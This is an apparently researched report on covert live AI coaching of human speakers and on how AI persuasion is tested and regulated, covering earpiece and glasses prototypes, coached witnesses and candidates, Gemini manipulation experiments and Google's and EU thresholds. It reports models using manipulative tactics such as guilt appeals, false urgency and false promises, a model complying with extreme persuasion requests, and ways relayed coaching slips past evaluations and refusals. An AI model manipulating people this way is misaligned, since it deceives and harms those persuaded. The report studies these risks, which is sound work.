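People were better at spotting machines in other tests. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), 17 people joined group chats with several AI models and classified the other participants correctly 72% of the time. The models' messages were much longer than people's, which may have given them away. Even so, only half of the participants they labelled human were human.

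Speech is harder for machines to fake. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested systems that listen and talk directly, and none of them passed. People correctly recognised 84% of the conversations that involved a machine. A human relay would solve this problem if the artificial voice gave the systems away, but not if the timing or wording did. Wording may well be part of it, since models have more practice with typed chat than with speech. Neuroscience News' *Why AI conversations still sound fake* covers research by Lucas Bietti and colleagues, who compared transcripts of real telephone calls with calls invented by GPT-4, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and two other models. Those models are now old, but good results in typed chat still do not guarantee that a line will sound natural when spoken.

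### Which of the old findings still apply

No published echoborg experiment appears to have used a large language model as the source, so what follows is inference from the chatbot experiments and the Turing tests.

Listeners should still explain strange speech by the visible speaker's character, because that tendency depends on the listener and not on the chatbot. Only three listeners in 20 thought of a machine when a woman was talking nonsense, and sensible replies should give them even less reason to. Corti predicted in 2015 that once a program could converse as well as a person, listeners would be as unsuspecting as they were with a human source. GPT-4.5 has met that condition in short typed conversations, but his prediction about listeners is still untested.

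But listeners have changed too. In 2015 few people had any experience of a chatbot that could hold a conversation, and hardly anyone would have imagined one speaking through a person. A listener today who thinks a speaker sounds scripted can easily wonder whether ChatGPT wrote the script. The old figure of three in 20 may therefore be too low for a modern audience, even though chatbots now produce much better words.

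Honest speakers would attract some of this extra suspicion. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2025), where each judge talked with only one partner, real people passed as human just 67% of the time, against 54% for GPT-4. These judges were looking for machines, so the figure would be higher in ordinary life, but it shows how often people can suspect a machine when there is none. Vocabulary is also becoming a less useful clue. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) reports that the words people use in speech have shifted since ChatGPT's release. In an accompanying experiment with 496 people, those who had played a short picture game with a chatbot were more likely to keep using its words afterwards. A fundraiser who talks to a chatbot every day may therefore sound like one even when it isn't supplying his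 words.

The awkwardness is less likely with current models, because much of it came from replies that ignored what the listener had just said, and current models seldom produce those. If a model already writes like a person, we also shouldn't expect a human speaker to make its words seem much more human-like than they do in text. In 2015, the speaker raised the human-likeness rating for Cleverbot's words but not for the volunteers' words.

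Listeners might still suspect that the words are not the speaker's own even if the awkwardness disappears. Language models tend to give long, well-organised answers, and a fundraiser who repeats one aloud may sound as if he memorised it. The donor would then have the same doubt as most of the echoborg listeners, but because the words were too polished for conversation rather than too incoherent. Instructing the model to write short, casual lines might avoid this, just as the persona helped GPT-4.5 in text. The pause before each reply is a separate problem, because it depends on the equipment as well as the model.

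## How does live AI coaching work, and what gives it away?

Corti and Gillespie's chatbots needed a researcher to type in what the listener said. Software can now do that step too, while the two people talk. Researchers have built several working prototypes, and courts and employers have started to deal with speakers who had live help. It is much less clear how often anyone notices that a speaker is getting help.

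### From a remark to a coached reply

Suppose the donor asks how many more beds the children's ward needs, and the fundraiser has forgotten. A microphone picks up her question, speech recognition turns it into text, and other software labels who said what. The assistant then has to determine whether he needs help. If he does, a language model writes a hint, which he hears in his ear or reads on a display. He then has to understand it, work it into a sentence and say it. Early errors carry through to later steps, so if speech recognition gets "beds" wrong, the hint may be useless.

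*LlamaPIE* (Chen, Batchelder and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does all of this on a Mac. It transcribes speech in chunks of about a second. A small language model processes the transcript and, at each silence, predicts whether the wearer needs help. If so, a larger model writes one to three words, and a synthetic voice reads them through a headset. The larger model can also output nothing, which corrects some of the smaller one's false alarms. Running only the small model continuously saves computing power, and it cut processing time by at least 64%.

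Both models also receive the hints the system has already given. When the researchers withheld that record, the small model triggered help two to three times as often. The larger model also receives a short written profile of the wearer, along with some recent events. For the fundraiser, those events might include last week's tour of the ward.

Most pauses in a conversation don't call for help. Talukder and Haque (2026), in *When to Assist and What to Suggest*, tested assistants at 28,058 pauses in the LlamaPIE dialogues, which a language model had largely written, and only about 12% of the pauses needed a hint. When the system had to decide both when to assist and what to suggest, it gave the expected hint word for word at 26% of the pauses that needed one, and 24% of all the hints it gave were exact matches. These figures understate its usefulness because they count near-synonyms as wrong.

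Talukder and Haque also found that removing the wearer's profile lowered the share of exact matches by about 25 percentage points, but using a larger model did not raise it. About half of the expected hints appeared word for word in the profile, so the task was largely to remind people of what they already knew. A larger model might help more when the task is to find a good argument. The tests also used only text, which leaves out tone of voice that might help distinguish a speaker who can't recall a word from one who has finished.

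Even people in the conversation may disagree about the right moment for an AI to contribute. *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026) describes a test based on real group chats, in which participants judged when an AI's contribution would have been welcome. They accepted several different moments and often disagreed with one another. A badly timed hint in an earpiece interrupts only the speaker, not everyone as a group chat message would, but the listener may see him falter.

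Advice on a display doesn't talk over the listener, but the speaker has to look at it. In *From Seeing to Acting*, a survey of smart glasses, Zhang, Chen and Liu (2026) describe some models that play sound near the ear and others that show text in front of the eye. They warn that help can arrive too late to be useful. In *ChatMuse*, Zhou, Alghofaili and colleagues (2026) tested a headset that showed one member of a small group up to 50 words of advice, including lines to say. The system offered help almost 90% of the times it checked whether to. LlamaPIE spoke far less often, with a response rate of about 6% on recordings of real practice interviews. A wearer can ignore text more easily than a voice in the ear, so a display can perhaps offer help more often.

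In the *ChatMuse* study, one wearer chose between reading out the suggested lines and picking keywords from them. Another had to translate the text into her own way of speaking, and would have preferred a list of topics. The looser relay described earlier therefore requires the speaker to compose a sentence while the others wait.

### What the in-ear hints achieved

Chen and colleagues tried LlamaPIE with 15 people. In each round, a participant spent three to five minutes reading about an unfamiliar subject, such as DNA computing or the life of a fictional person, then had a casual conversation that included one easy question and two difficult ones about the text. Everyone did this without help, with LlamaPIE, and with GPT-4o open on a web page.

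| Help available | Correct answers | Average delay before answering | How disruptive participants found it (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.0% | 3.29 seconds | Not applicable |
| LlamaPIE's spoken hints | 86.7% | 4.89 seconds | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o on request | 88.9% | 13.38 seconds | 4.73 |

LlamaPIE's hints helped about as much as GPT-4o's and slowed people down far less. Everyone did the unaided round first, so practice may explain a little of the improvement, but is unlikely to explain a 50-point gain on a new subject. The study shows that people can hear a very short hint during a conversation, understand it and use it within seconds.

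However, it tested recall rather than persuasion. Each question had a right answer that a word or two could supply, just as "twelve beds" would answer the donor's question about beds. But if she then says, "I already give to two other hospitals," no reply is correct in that sense, and whether one works depends on her. A three-word hint can remind the fundraiser of a fact or a topic, but he has to build the argument himself. Longer hints would give him more of the argument but take longer to hear and repeat.

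The study also doesn't show whether the questioners could detect when someone had help. With help, the average delay rose by only 1.6 seconds. Answering times varied by more than that from one answer to the next even without help, so a listener would learn very little from timing a single answer.

### A witness in smart glasses

In *UAB Business Enterprise & Anor v Oneta Limited & Ors* (2026), a High Court dispute in London over who owned a property company, the judge found that a witness had received coaching through smart glasses while he gave evidence, though the coach was a person rather than an AI.

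The witness, Laimonas Jakstys, was one of the claimants and spoke through an interpreter. From the start of his cross-examination, he paused before answering, even after the interpreter had finished translating. After several questions, the opposing barrister told the judge that she could hear interference coming from around him. She knew about smart glasses and asked whether he could take his glasses off. The interpreter, sitting beside him, had heard it too. The judge told him to remove the glasses. A few questions later, a voice came out of the mobile phone in his jacket.

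The judge found that there was "clearly someone on the mobile phone" talking to the witness. His call log showed repeated calls that day to a contact saved as "abra kadabra", the last of them three minutes before he was due in the witness box. He said the contact was a taxi driver, and that he had been calling to say he didn't know when he would finish. The judge did not believe him and concluded that the last call had stayed connected to his glasses while he gave evidence. The other side argued that the coach was a lawyer watching by video link, but the judge did not need to decide who it was.

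ChatGPT comes into the case only because the witness mentioned it. He denied using the glasses to receive answers and said he thought ChatGPT had caused the voice. The judge held that this explanation "lacks any credibility", so it would be wrong to cite the case as an example of AI coaching. The case does show that someone can receive live help through ordinary-looking glasses in a formal setting, and a language model's answers could be delivered the same way.

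The judge rejected all of his evidence, partly because of the coaching. She also found that other people had prepared his written statements and that he kept returning to a script instead of answering the question. He had apparently received help both before and during his testimony, so a listener who noticed an odd answer would have had trouble telling which kind of help had produced it.

### Job interviews

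Candidates in remote job interviews can easily read answers from a screen. One such case reached the Health and Care Professions Tribunal Service (HCPTS), which hears misconduct cases against UK health workers. *Aiwanehi Sandra Aigbokhaevbo* (2026) concerns a dietitian who applied for an entry-level hospital job and had a video interview in March 2024.

Her three interviewers said she answered two general questions enthusiastically and spontaneously. When they moved on to clinical questions, she hesitated, asked them to repeat the questions and repeated the questions herself. She then gave fluent answers that sounded like a textbook and went well beyond what the job required, while her eyes moved from side to side. All three concluded she was reading from a screen. She denied using AI and said she had been checking her router because the connection was poor.

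The tribunal panel decided that she had probably used AI, and struck her off the professional register. It relied on inconsistencies in her account and on the interviewers' notes, which it accepted they had written independently. It drew no conclusion from one interviewer's attempt to reproduce her answers with ChatGPT. The panel applied the normal tribunal standard, the balance of probabilities, so it had to find AI use more likely than not. A researcher measuring detection would need to know for certain what was on her screen.

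Surveys provide weak evidence that secret AI use in job interviews is common. In a 2025 survey by Blind, an anonymous networking app, 20% of US workers said they had secretly used AI in job interviews, according to Built In, a technology news and jobs site. Blind's users may not be typical workers, and nobody checked their answers. SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, reports that 59% of hiring managers in a 2026 survey said they suspected candidates of using AI during live assessments, but the survey doesn't show how often they were right.

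Many interviewers doubt that they can tell when a candidate is using AI. In a survey reported in *Four Years of GenAI* (2026), 27% of people involved in hiring were very or extremely confident that they could distinguish AI-assisted work from a candidate's real skill during an interview, while 36% were only slightly confident or not confident at all. Even the confident ones may be wrong, since they may never have learned about the candidates they missed. *Artificial Intelligence can Recognize Whether a Job Applicant is Selling and/or Lying* (2026) cites earlier studies in which trained interviewers had limited success at spotting how candidates were managing the impression they made, honestly or otherwise. Those results may not apply to live AI coaching, because a candidate who reads out a model's answer may not behave like one who exaggerates.

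### The possible clues

*Delay* is the clue people mention most often, but it is a poor one because people also pause when they are nervous, forgetful or inventing something. The witness in the Oneta case paused while he was wearing the glasses, but he also hesitated a good deal after he had lost them. Another witness in the same trial kept asking for questions to be repeated. The judge found that he used the interpreter's translation as time to compose his replies, but she did not find that anyone was coaching him live. Chen and colleagues measured how much delay an assistant adds, but they did not ask anyone to judge from a pause whether a speaker had help.

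Researchers have tested gaze more directly. In *ChatAR*, Fujimoto (2025) had 16 students sit in pairs. One student wore a headset and silently read text on its display while trying to hide it, and the other estimated how much of the time the wearer seemed to be reading. The wearer was reading the whole time, but the observers' average estimate was 51% with a conventional display and 29% with a display designed to be less distracting. Because the wearer had something to read in every trial, we cannot tell how often the observers would have suspected someone who was merely looking around.

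Fujimoto then had each student chat with an experimenter for two minutes with AI help and two minutes without. The experimenter wore the headset both times, and the students did not know what had changed. They rated his eye movements about equally appropriate, at 5.7 out of 7 with help and 5.6 without. But the same practised user took part in every conversation, and the dietitian's interviewers had noticed eye movements without being asked to look for them. A beginner reading long answers from a laptop probably gives more away, while someone using an earpiece has nothing to read.

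The style of the words can also seem wrong. In the *ChatMuse* study, Zhou and colleagues asked the other members of each group about the person wearing the headset. Most said they could barely tell the difference when that person had help, but a few described someone who was "giving a speech" or seemed "less genuine". One group remembered a man suddenly remarking on how sunny the Bahamas were while the others were talking about Cuba. One of Fujimoto's students complained that the topic had changed before he had finished with it. Abrupt changes of subject may be a better clue than polished wording, since they come from a hint written for an earlier point in the conversation. The *ChatMuse* remarks come from only six groups, though, and the listeners could see the headset, which covered the wearer's eyes and gave them a reason to look for its effects.

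Noise from the equipment led to the discovery in the Oneta case, but that is one incident and not an experiment. Saara Idelbi, a barrister quoted in Legal Futures' *High Court*, expects the next coach to be an AI and points out that text on a display or audio through an earbud might not cause the same interference. The device itself is a more general warning sign. Chen and colleagues note that people can see a headset or earbuds, which might discourage misuse. That will help less as such devices become ordinary, because a donor who sees them every day has little reason to ask what they are for. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (Gao, Sui and colleagues, 2026) cites market figures in which shipments of smart glasses without displays more than doubled in 2025.

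Many people recommend checking whether a speaker can elaborate. Some of the hiring staff in *Four Years of GenAI* ask candidates to explain their work, which they consider hard to fake even with AI. *Yesterday's Interviews for Today's Engineers* (2026) likewise recommends follow-up questions about decisions the candidate made, because a correct answer no longer shows who did the reasoning. The advice is sensible, but it doesn't show how many coached candidates would fail. A live coach, unlike a memorised script, can also answer the follow-up. Questions about the speaker's own past are harder for a model unless it has a good profile of him, and both LlamaPIE and Talukder and Haque's assistant rely on such a profile.

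### Why known cases give no detection rate

A detection rate is the share of coached speakers who are noticed. Court and tribunal records can't provide this rate because they include only speakers who were noticed, and only some of those. The witness and the dietitian could be two of three people who had live help, or two of twenty thousand, and the records would look the same.

Known cases also give a misleading idea of the clues. The Oneta judgment mentions interference because a barrister heard it. If another witness used silent equipment and answered promptly, no judgment would mention the coaching, and a lawyer who studied the published cases would conclude that coached witnesses tend to have noisy equipment and answer slowly. Some of the people who are noticed may also be innocent. An interviewer who accused every hesitant candidate would catch most of the coached ones but would also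 accuse many who were only nervous.

The job surveys can't give us a detection rate, because the 59% is a share of managers who suspect candidates and the 20% is a share of workers who admit to using AI. A manager who has interviewed fifty people and doubted one of them could be among the 59%. To calculate a detection rate, somebody has to know in advance which speakers have help, as Corti and Gillespie did in the laboratory.

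## What do current evaluations and rules assume about who is speaking?

Even a perfect detection rate would not measure whether a hidden coach changes anyone's mind. AI developers usually measure persuasion with a *direct-dialogue evaluation*, in which the model converses with the person it is trying to persuade. Google's safety threshold for manipulation and one of the European Union's transparency rules also refer to people who interact with an AI. A donor having coffee with an AI-coached fundraiser is interacting with the fundraiser rather than the AI.

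### Nine studies of one chatbot

Akbulut and colleagues, whose counts of manipulative cues came up earlier, tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Their nine studies covered public policy, investing and health in each country.

Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy studies, they rated their support for a proposal, such as letting American police use live facial recognition in public. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary sum, $1,000 in the US, between a steady fund and a risky one. In the health studies, they chose between two supplements, such as a strong sleep aid that can leave people groggy and a gentler one that takes longer to work.

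The researchers then split the participants at random into three groups. One group read information cards that favoured one side. The other two discussed the topic by text for at least five exchanges with Gemini, which had hidden instructions to win them over to one side. For the *explicit steering* group, the researchers instructed Gemini to use particular manipulative tactics. For the *non-explicit steering* group, they gave it the same goal but no specific tactics, and instructed it not to deceive people or make things up.

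Afterwards, the participants gave their view again and had two chances to act on it. In the policy studies, they could sign a petition and give some of their bonus payment, up to $3 in the US, to a campaign group. In the finance studies, they could ask to see an adviser and stake extra bonus money on their chosen investment. In the health studies, they could ask for a consultation and trade some of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. The researchers had invented the campaign groups, funds and supplements, and told the participants so at the end.

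People who started on the opposite side from the one the cards or Gemini favoured counted as changing sides if they crossed the midpoint of the scale. Everyone else counted as strengthening their view if they moved at least halfway from their starting point to the favoured end, for example from 60 to 80. These are the shares who changed sides or committed money:

| Topic | Outcome | Read cards | Gemini given only a goal | Gemini told to manipulate |
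|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Public policy | Committed money | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance | Changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance | Committed money | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health | Changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health | Committed money | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Gemini was most persuasive about investments. The odds of changing sides were at least three times as high after chatting with Gemini as after reading the cards, and significantly more people staked their bonus. On public policy, Gemini changed more minds than the cards did and persuaded more people to sign a petition, but the small rise in donations could be due to chance.

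In the health studies, Gemini changed more minds than the cards only when instructed to manipulate, and even then it had no significant effect on what people did. When given only a goal, it was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing preferences. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that safety training on health topics may have made Gemini stick closely to the information in its instructions, since participants found it repetitive and not very knowledgeable.

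The health cards were also unusually persuasive. They looked like reviews from a focus group, whereas the policy cards looked like summaries of search results. The same chatbot can seem less persuasive when it is compared with better cards, so part of the difference between topics may come from the cards.

A chat also differs from a set of cards in more than its arguments, because people can ask questions and get answers. These studies therefore show how much more persuasive a conversation with Gemini is than reading the cards, but they don't compare Gemini with a human persuader or measure relay uplift.

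The results for participants in India also differed significantly from those for participants in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. On policy and health, participants in India were more likely to commit money even though their views strengthened less. A researcher who asked only about opinions would have missed this. A donor may likewise give more without thinking any better of the hospital.

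### More manipulation did not reliably mean more persuasion

The researchers measured Gemini's tactics separately from its success. A language model checked each of Gemini's messages in the policy studies for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt or fear, false urgency, false promises and attacks on another group. Gemini used these cues more than three times as often when instructed to manipulate. But in those studies, the versions with and without that instruction did not differ significantly on any of the four outcomes.

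The more manipulative instructions did have a greater effect on some other measures, leading more people to strengthen their views on investments, and more people to strengthen their views and more to change sides on health. But the researchers counted cues only in the policy studies, so we don't know how much more manipulative Gemini became on the other two topics.

People were less likely to adopt the position Gemini argued for in conversations where it appealed to guilt or fear, and more likely to do so when it attacked another group or cast doubt on their sources of information. These are correlations, and the researchers did not correct for having tested many of them. Causation may also run the other way. If Gemini tends to appeal to guilt when people are already resisting, those appeals will correlate with failure even if they don't make it less persuasive.

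The cue counts are uncertain. The language model that did the counting was right about 95% of the time on clear examples, but agreed with human raters only 57% of the time on a set of difficult ones. Experts who reviewed a few of the difficult messages hardly agreed with the model or with the other human raters. People evidently have trouble deciding where a strong argument becomes manipulative, and a better language model would not solve that problem.

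Akbulut and colleagues list several limits of their study. The experiment was online, and nobody could come to real harm. They tested only text, studied individuals rather than groups, and did not examine highly personalised influence on vulnerable people. They also considered only the risk of the model itself manipulating someone, not the risk of people using it to produce manipulative content for other kinds of influence campaign. A fundraiser with an earpiece is much closer to using the model as a tool in this way.

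Google plans to extend the research next to audio, video and images, and to models that can take actions (King, 2026, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*). Audio tests would measure how well a model persuades by voice, but the listener would still be hearing the model rather than somebody she knows.

### Tests without human listeners

Experiments with thousands of people are slow and expensive. According to Gausen, the most common tests of AI influence are automated. Some check whether a model refuses to influence people in unacceptable ways, and others have it talk with a simulated user.

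*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) is a large test of the second kind. In it, 13 models advised a simulated person in 1,000 situations, such as a difficult purchase or a career decision. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the person, with a personality and some psychological weaknesses, and each conversation lasted four turns. Another copy of GPT-4o then scored the adviser on 15 manipulation strategies. It could read the adviser's private reasoning as well as its replies, so it could look for motives that no human listener would have seen.

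In this test, manipulation appeared to work very well. The more manipulative an adviser was, the less the simulated person resisted, with a correlation of −0.89, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. That is hard to reconcile with Google's results from real people. The correlation may be so strong partly because each data point averaged all the conversations one model had in one type of situation, which hides a lot of variation between conversations. GPT-4o may also have given in because it was playing a vulnerable character who would be expected to.

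Akbulut and colleagues also ran simulated conversations, which allows a more direct comparison. With simulated participants, Gemini used manipulative cues in 64.5% of its messages when told to manipulate and in 22.3% when given only a goal. Both rates are more than double those with real people. The researchers think simulated participants probably behave differently in conversation. The researchers could also give Gemini more aggressive instructions when no real person would read its messages, which may explain some of the gap.

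Simulated listeners are useful for checking which tactics a model tries each time a developer changes it. They are a poor substitute for the donor, because she knows the fundraiser, can see his face and hears him hesitate, and a text-only simulation leaves all of this out.

### What changes when a person passes on the words

Direct-dialogue evaluations rely on several assumptions that no longer hold when a fundraiser speaks for the model. Losing some of these assumptions might make the model less persuasive than the chat results suggest, while losing others might make it more persuasive. Nobody appears to have measured these effects separately for a modern language model, so their directions are inferred from related evidence.

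In a chat, the model addresses its target as itself. Google's participants knew they were talking to a chatbot, and those in the policy studies rated its knowledge at about 4.3 out of 5. When a fundraiser delivers the model's words, the donor judges them by what she thinks of him, as Corti and Gillespie's panels did with the boy and the man. She may find the model's arguments more persuasive if she has trusted him for years, but if she thinks he would say anything for a donation, she may discount a point she would have accepted from a machine with no obvious stake. Hiding the model could therefore raise or lower its measured effect.

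A chatbot also receives every reply as the person typed it. A model coaching a fundraiser depends on a microphone and speech recognition, and if it gave all its advice the evening before, it receives no replies at all. Either way, it has less information, which should reduce its effect. The fundraiser can make up for some of this because he can see the donor frown or look at her watch and respond himself. But unless the system has a camera, the model has no input showing why he changed the subject.

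The effect should usually be smaller too because the model doesn't control the wording. Gemini's participants could read and reread every word it wrote. A fundraiser has to shorten a long argument to what he can repeat or remember, as Corti and Gillespie's professor did when he spoke through the boy. The main exception is a fundraiser who knows how the donor talks and can put the model's point in terms that mean more to her.

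Late hints would lower the measured effect of live coaching, but timing could also raise it. Google's participants had a single session with a stranger, while a fundraiser can save an argument for months and use it when the donor mentions her will. An experiment that followed fundraisers and donors for that long might find a larger effect than any single chat.

Finally, the fundraiser decides which of the model's messages to pass on, and he may leave out the false deadline. Nobody does this in a direct-dialogue evaluation. This selection, too, could make the model more or less persuasive. Google's results give some reason to doubt that a scrupulous fundraiser would make it less so. If appeals to guilt put people off, a fundraiser who drops them might persuade the donor more often than the model would have by itself. The count of manipulative cues would then go down while donations went up.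 A careless fundraiser, however, could drop the best arguments and keep the worst.

Scoring the tactics also becomes harder, because software that checks messages for manipulative cues works best on complete messages. The hint "Ask about her grandson" contains no threat, lie or appeal to guilt, so it would probably pass. But if the boy was once a patient on the ward, the fundraiser may use the hint to make the donor feel she owes the hospital something. Scoring only the model's output would then understate the manipulation, and scoring only the fundraiser's speech would not show whether the idea was his.

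### Google's threshold for manipulation

In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, a set of procedures for deciding when a model is dangerous enough to need extra safeguards. Version 3.1 came out in April 2026, and Rijo (2026) reports in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* that it was still the newest listed version in late September.

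Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the manipulation threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes contexts. The change must happen "over the course of interactions with the model", and it must be reasonable to expect additional harm on a severe scale as a result. Google calls the threshold exploratory because research on manipulation as a severe risk is at an early stage.

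According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro was more persuasive than the comparison material without generative AI, but not significantly more so than earlier models. It stayed below the alert level that Google sets as an early warning. Google judged the model by its effects on people rather than by its tactics, because the framework concerns what models can cause. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) again includes a separate assessment of harmful manipulation, with independent outside testing.

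The threshold does not specify whose beliefs have to change. If a model persuades the fundraiser during a month of conversations, that clearly counts, because he interacted with the model and his beliefs changed. When a coached fundraiser persuades a donor, he interacts with the model but the donor's beliefs change. On a broad reading this also counts, since her beliefs change in the course of his interaction with the model. On a narrow reading it does not, because the person whose beliefs change must be the one who interacted with the model.

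King supports the narrow reading, describing the threshold as a way to track changes to beliefs and behaviour "in direct human-AI interactions". But Google classes manipulation as a form of misuse and describes the risk more broadly, as people misusing highly manipulative models in ways that could cause large-scale harm. A political campaign that gave all its canvassers a manipulative AI coach would fit that description. So relays seem to fall within the risk Google describes, but perhaps outside the threshold it uses to detect that risk.

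Google's thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks suit a relay better because they depend on how much a model helps a person cause harm, beyond what would happen without generative AI. Relay uplift applies the same idea to persuasion. If Google worded its manipulation threshold this way, it would have to test people who use the model to persuade others, and Gemini 3 Pro's results from chats would no longer be enough to clear the model.

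A good reason to concentrate on direct conversations anyway is that a chatbot can talk to millions of people at once, whereas each fundraiser can talk to only one donor at a time, so severe harm is easier to imagine from the chatbot. This reason is weaker where a few listeners have a lot of power. A minister who would never discuss a bill with a chatbot may well discuss it with a lobbyist, and one such conversation could affect more people than thousands of chats with ordinary voters.

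For biological, chemical and similar weapons, Google now also tracks a lower level of capability, at which a model could contribute to significant but not severe harm. It has no such level for manipulation, so a model that coached salespeople to talk thousands of customers into bad investments might still fall below the only manipulation threshold.

Google also recommends less costly security for manipulative models than it otherwise might, partly because it expects society to be able to defend itself against their large-scale misuse. It does not specify the defences. If they include labels on AI-generated content or people's wariness of chatbots, those defences will not protect a listener who does not know that an AI is involved.

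### Other companies' tests

Like Google, xAI tests for manipulation before releasing a model. Its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) includes an assessment of harmful manipulation, alongside weapons and cybersecurity, under the company's own risk framework. Akbulut and colleagues note that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have referred to manipulation or related ideas in public documents about their models, but such a reference is a weaker commitment than a threshold that triggers safeguards.

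Outside researchers have tested whether these companies' models agree to persuade people of harmful things. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, found that recent GPT and Claude models almost never complied on topics such as radicalisation, whereas Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request. The study tested only willingness, so it doesn't show how persuasive the models would have been.

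A refusal in such a test also may not carry over to a relay. The fundraiser asks for help with a conversation without asking the model to manipulate anybody, and his request looks much like one from a nervous speaker who wants to make a fair case. In Shah, Kartik and Karkar's pilot, merely asking for a sharper statement brought more manipulative help. A model that reliably refuses to radicalise a stranger might still give a fundraiser a misleading line about matching funds, because nothing about the request is extreme.

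### What the EU rules cover

Three parts of the EU's rules apply to manipulation by AI. According to Akbulut and colleagues, two of them, Article 5 of the Artificial Intelligence Act and the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models, define harmful manipulation mainly by its outcome. Article 5 bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities only where these practices "cause or are likely to cause" significant harm.

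No ethical experiment can test that condition directly. Google's studies can show that a model can change what people do with a dollar or two, but someone then has to judge whether it could also change what they do with their savings.

As Akbulut and colleagues describe it, the ban depends on the technique and the harm, and doesn't require the AI to address its victim directly, so it could cover AI persuasion delivered through a person. Suppose a coaching system tells a salesman to exploit an elderly customer's confusion, and she loses her savings. A lawyer could argue that the system exploited her vulnerability and the salesman only delivered the pitch. The salesman's employer could reply that he chose to follow the suggestion, and that the law already has rules for dishonest salesmen. The case against the system would be stronger if he repeated its words exactly than if it gave him only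 a general hint.

Most covert coaching would fall outside the ban because it would not cause significant harm. For example, a donor who gives $75 instead of $60 has not been significantly harmed, even if she would be annoyed to learn how it happened.

The code of practice also defines manipulation by outcomes, so harm that reaches people through a human speaker could count as manipulation. But a developer who relies on direct-dialogue evaluations will not have measured that harm, and could report a low risk in good faith.

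Article 50(1) of the Act comes closest to the donor's situation because it concerns what people know rather than how much harm they suffer. It requires that people be told they are dealing with an AI, but it applies only to systems that interact directly with people. Read literally, it covers the fundraiser, who already knows he is using an AI, but not the donor, who interacts only with him.

The word "directly" could arguably be read more broadly when the fundraiser repeats everything the model tells him to say. The microphone picks up the donor's questions, the model composes the answers, and the fundraiser adds only his voice and face. In substance she is conversing with a machine, as Corti and Gillespie's participants were when they met the woman who spoke for a chatbot. But this reading stretches the word a long way, and it becomes harder to defend as the fundraiser contributes more.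 If he paraphrases the model, works from hints or prepared with it the night before, it is hard to say that the donor is interacting with the system at all.

Even on the broad reading, the usual ways of giving notice would not inform the donor. A message on the fundraiser's screen or an announcement in his earpiece would reach only the fundraiser, who already knows he is using an AI. The donor would find out only if he told her or if the device made the announcement aloud.

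## Is an AI more or less persuasive when a person delivers its words?

How much these gaps in the tests and rules matter depends on how persuasive a model remains when a person delivers its words. A fundraiser can pass on far fewer words than a chatbot can type, which should make the model less persuasive. But the donor doesn't know that a machine is involved, and may trust the fundraiser or have known him for years. Any of these could make the model more persuasive. The evidence on each of these effects comes mostly from typed conversations.

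Even a fundraiser who persuades less than the same model would in a direct chat may still show a large relay uplift.

### What the AI can do by itself

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* shows how persuasive models are when nothing slows them down. Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. These people chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader, without being told which. In the first three experiments, they discussed one of ten British policy proposals and rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

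The human persuaders included ordinary members of an online panel, winners of a four-round persuasion tournament, world championship debaters and professional canvassers. To help the experts perform well, the researchers let the debaters practise on real participants beforehand and gave the canvassers the topics a week ahead. The canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations before, earned £140 an hour. The experts could also compete for cash bonuses of £1,000.

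The AI was still more persuasive than the humans. It moved people about 14 points further than the control conversation did, and about 6 points further than either the debaters or the canvassers. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups. The best human persuader, a debater who had received extra coaching, had an estimated individual effect of 9.9 points.

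The fourth experiment was closer to the fundraiser's job. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after chatting with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers, whose firm had raised money for that charity for seven years. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and Claude increased it by 21.3 pence. Claude had instructions to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. It persuaded more people to give, and those who gave also gave more.

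Most of the effect on opinions wore off. When the researchers followed up in September 2026 with people who had discussed policy five to ten months earlier, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months after the first.

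### The AI at human speed

*Throughput* is the rate at which a persuader delivers words, and the AI's was enormous. To find out how much this contributed, Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI down in their second experiment. They made it wait before each reply and adjusted its instructions daily until its messages were about as long as a debater's. In the same experiment, they gave the debaters a coaching tool. The average results were these:

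| Persuader | Words per message | Wait before each message | How far it fell short of the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | 6.0 points |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.1 points |
| AI held to human speed | 55 | 92 seconds | 4.2 points |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 second | Not applicable |

The restricted AI was 4.2 points less persuasive than the unrestricted AI and only tied with the coached debaters. It kept people talking for as many turns, so the loss did not come from bored participants leaving early. Participants rated it 7.5 points more human-like, but it said less, and they rated its arguments nearly 12 points weaker.

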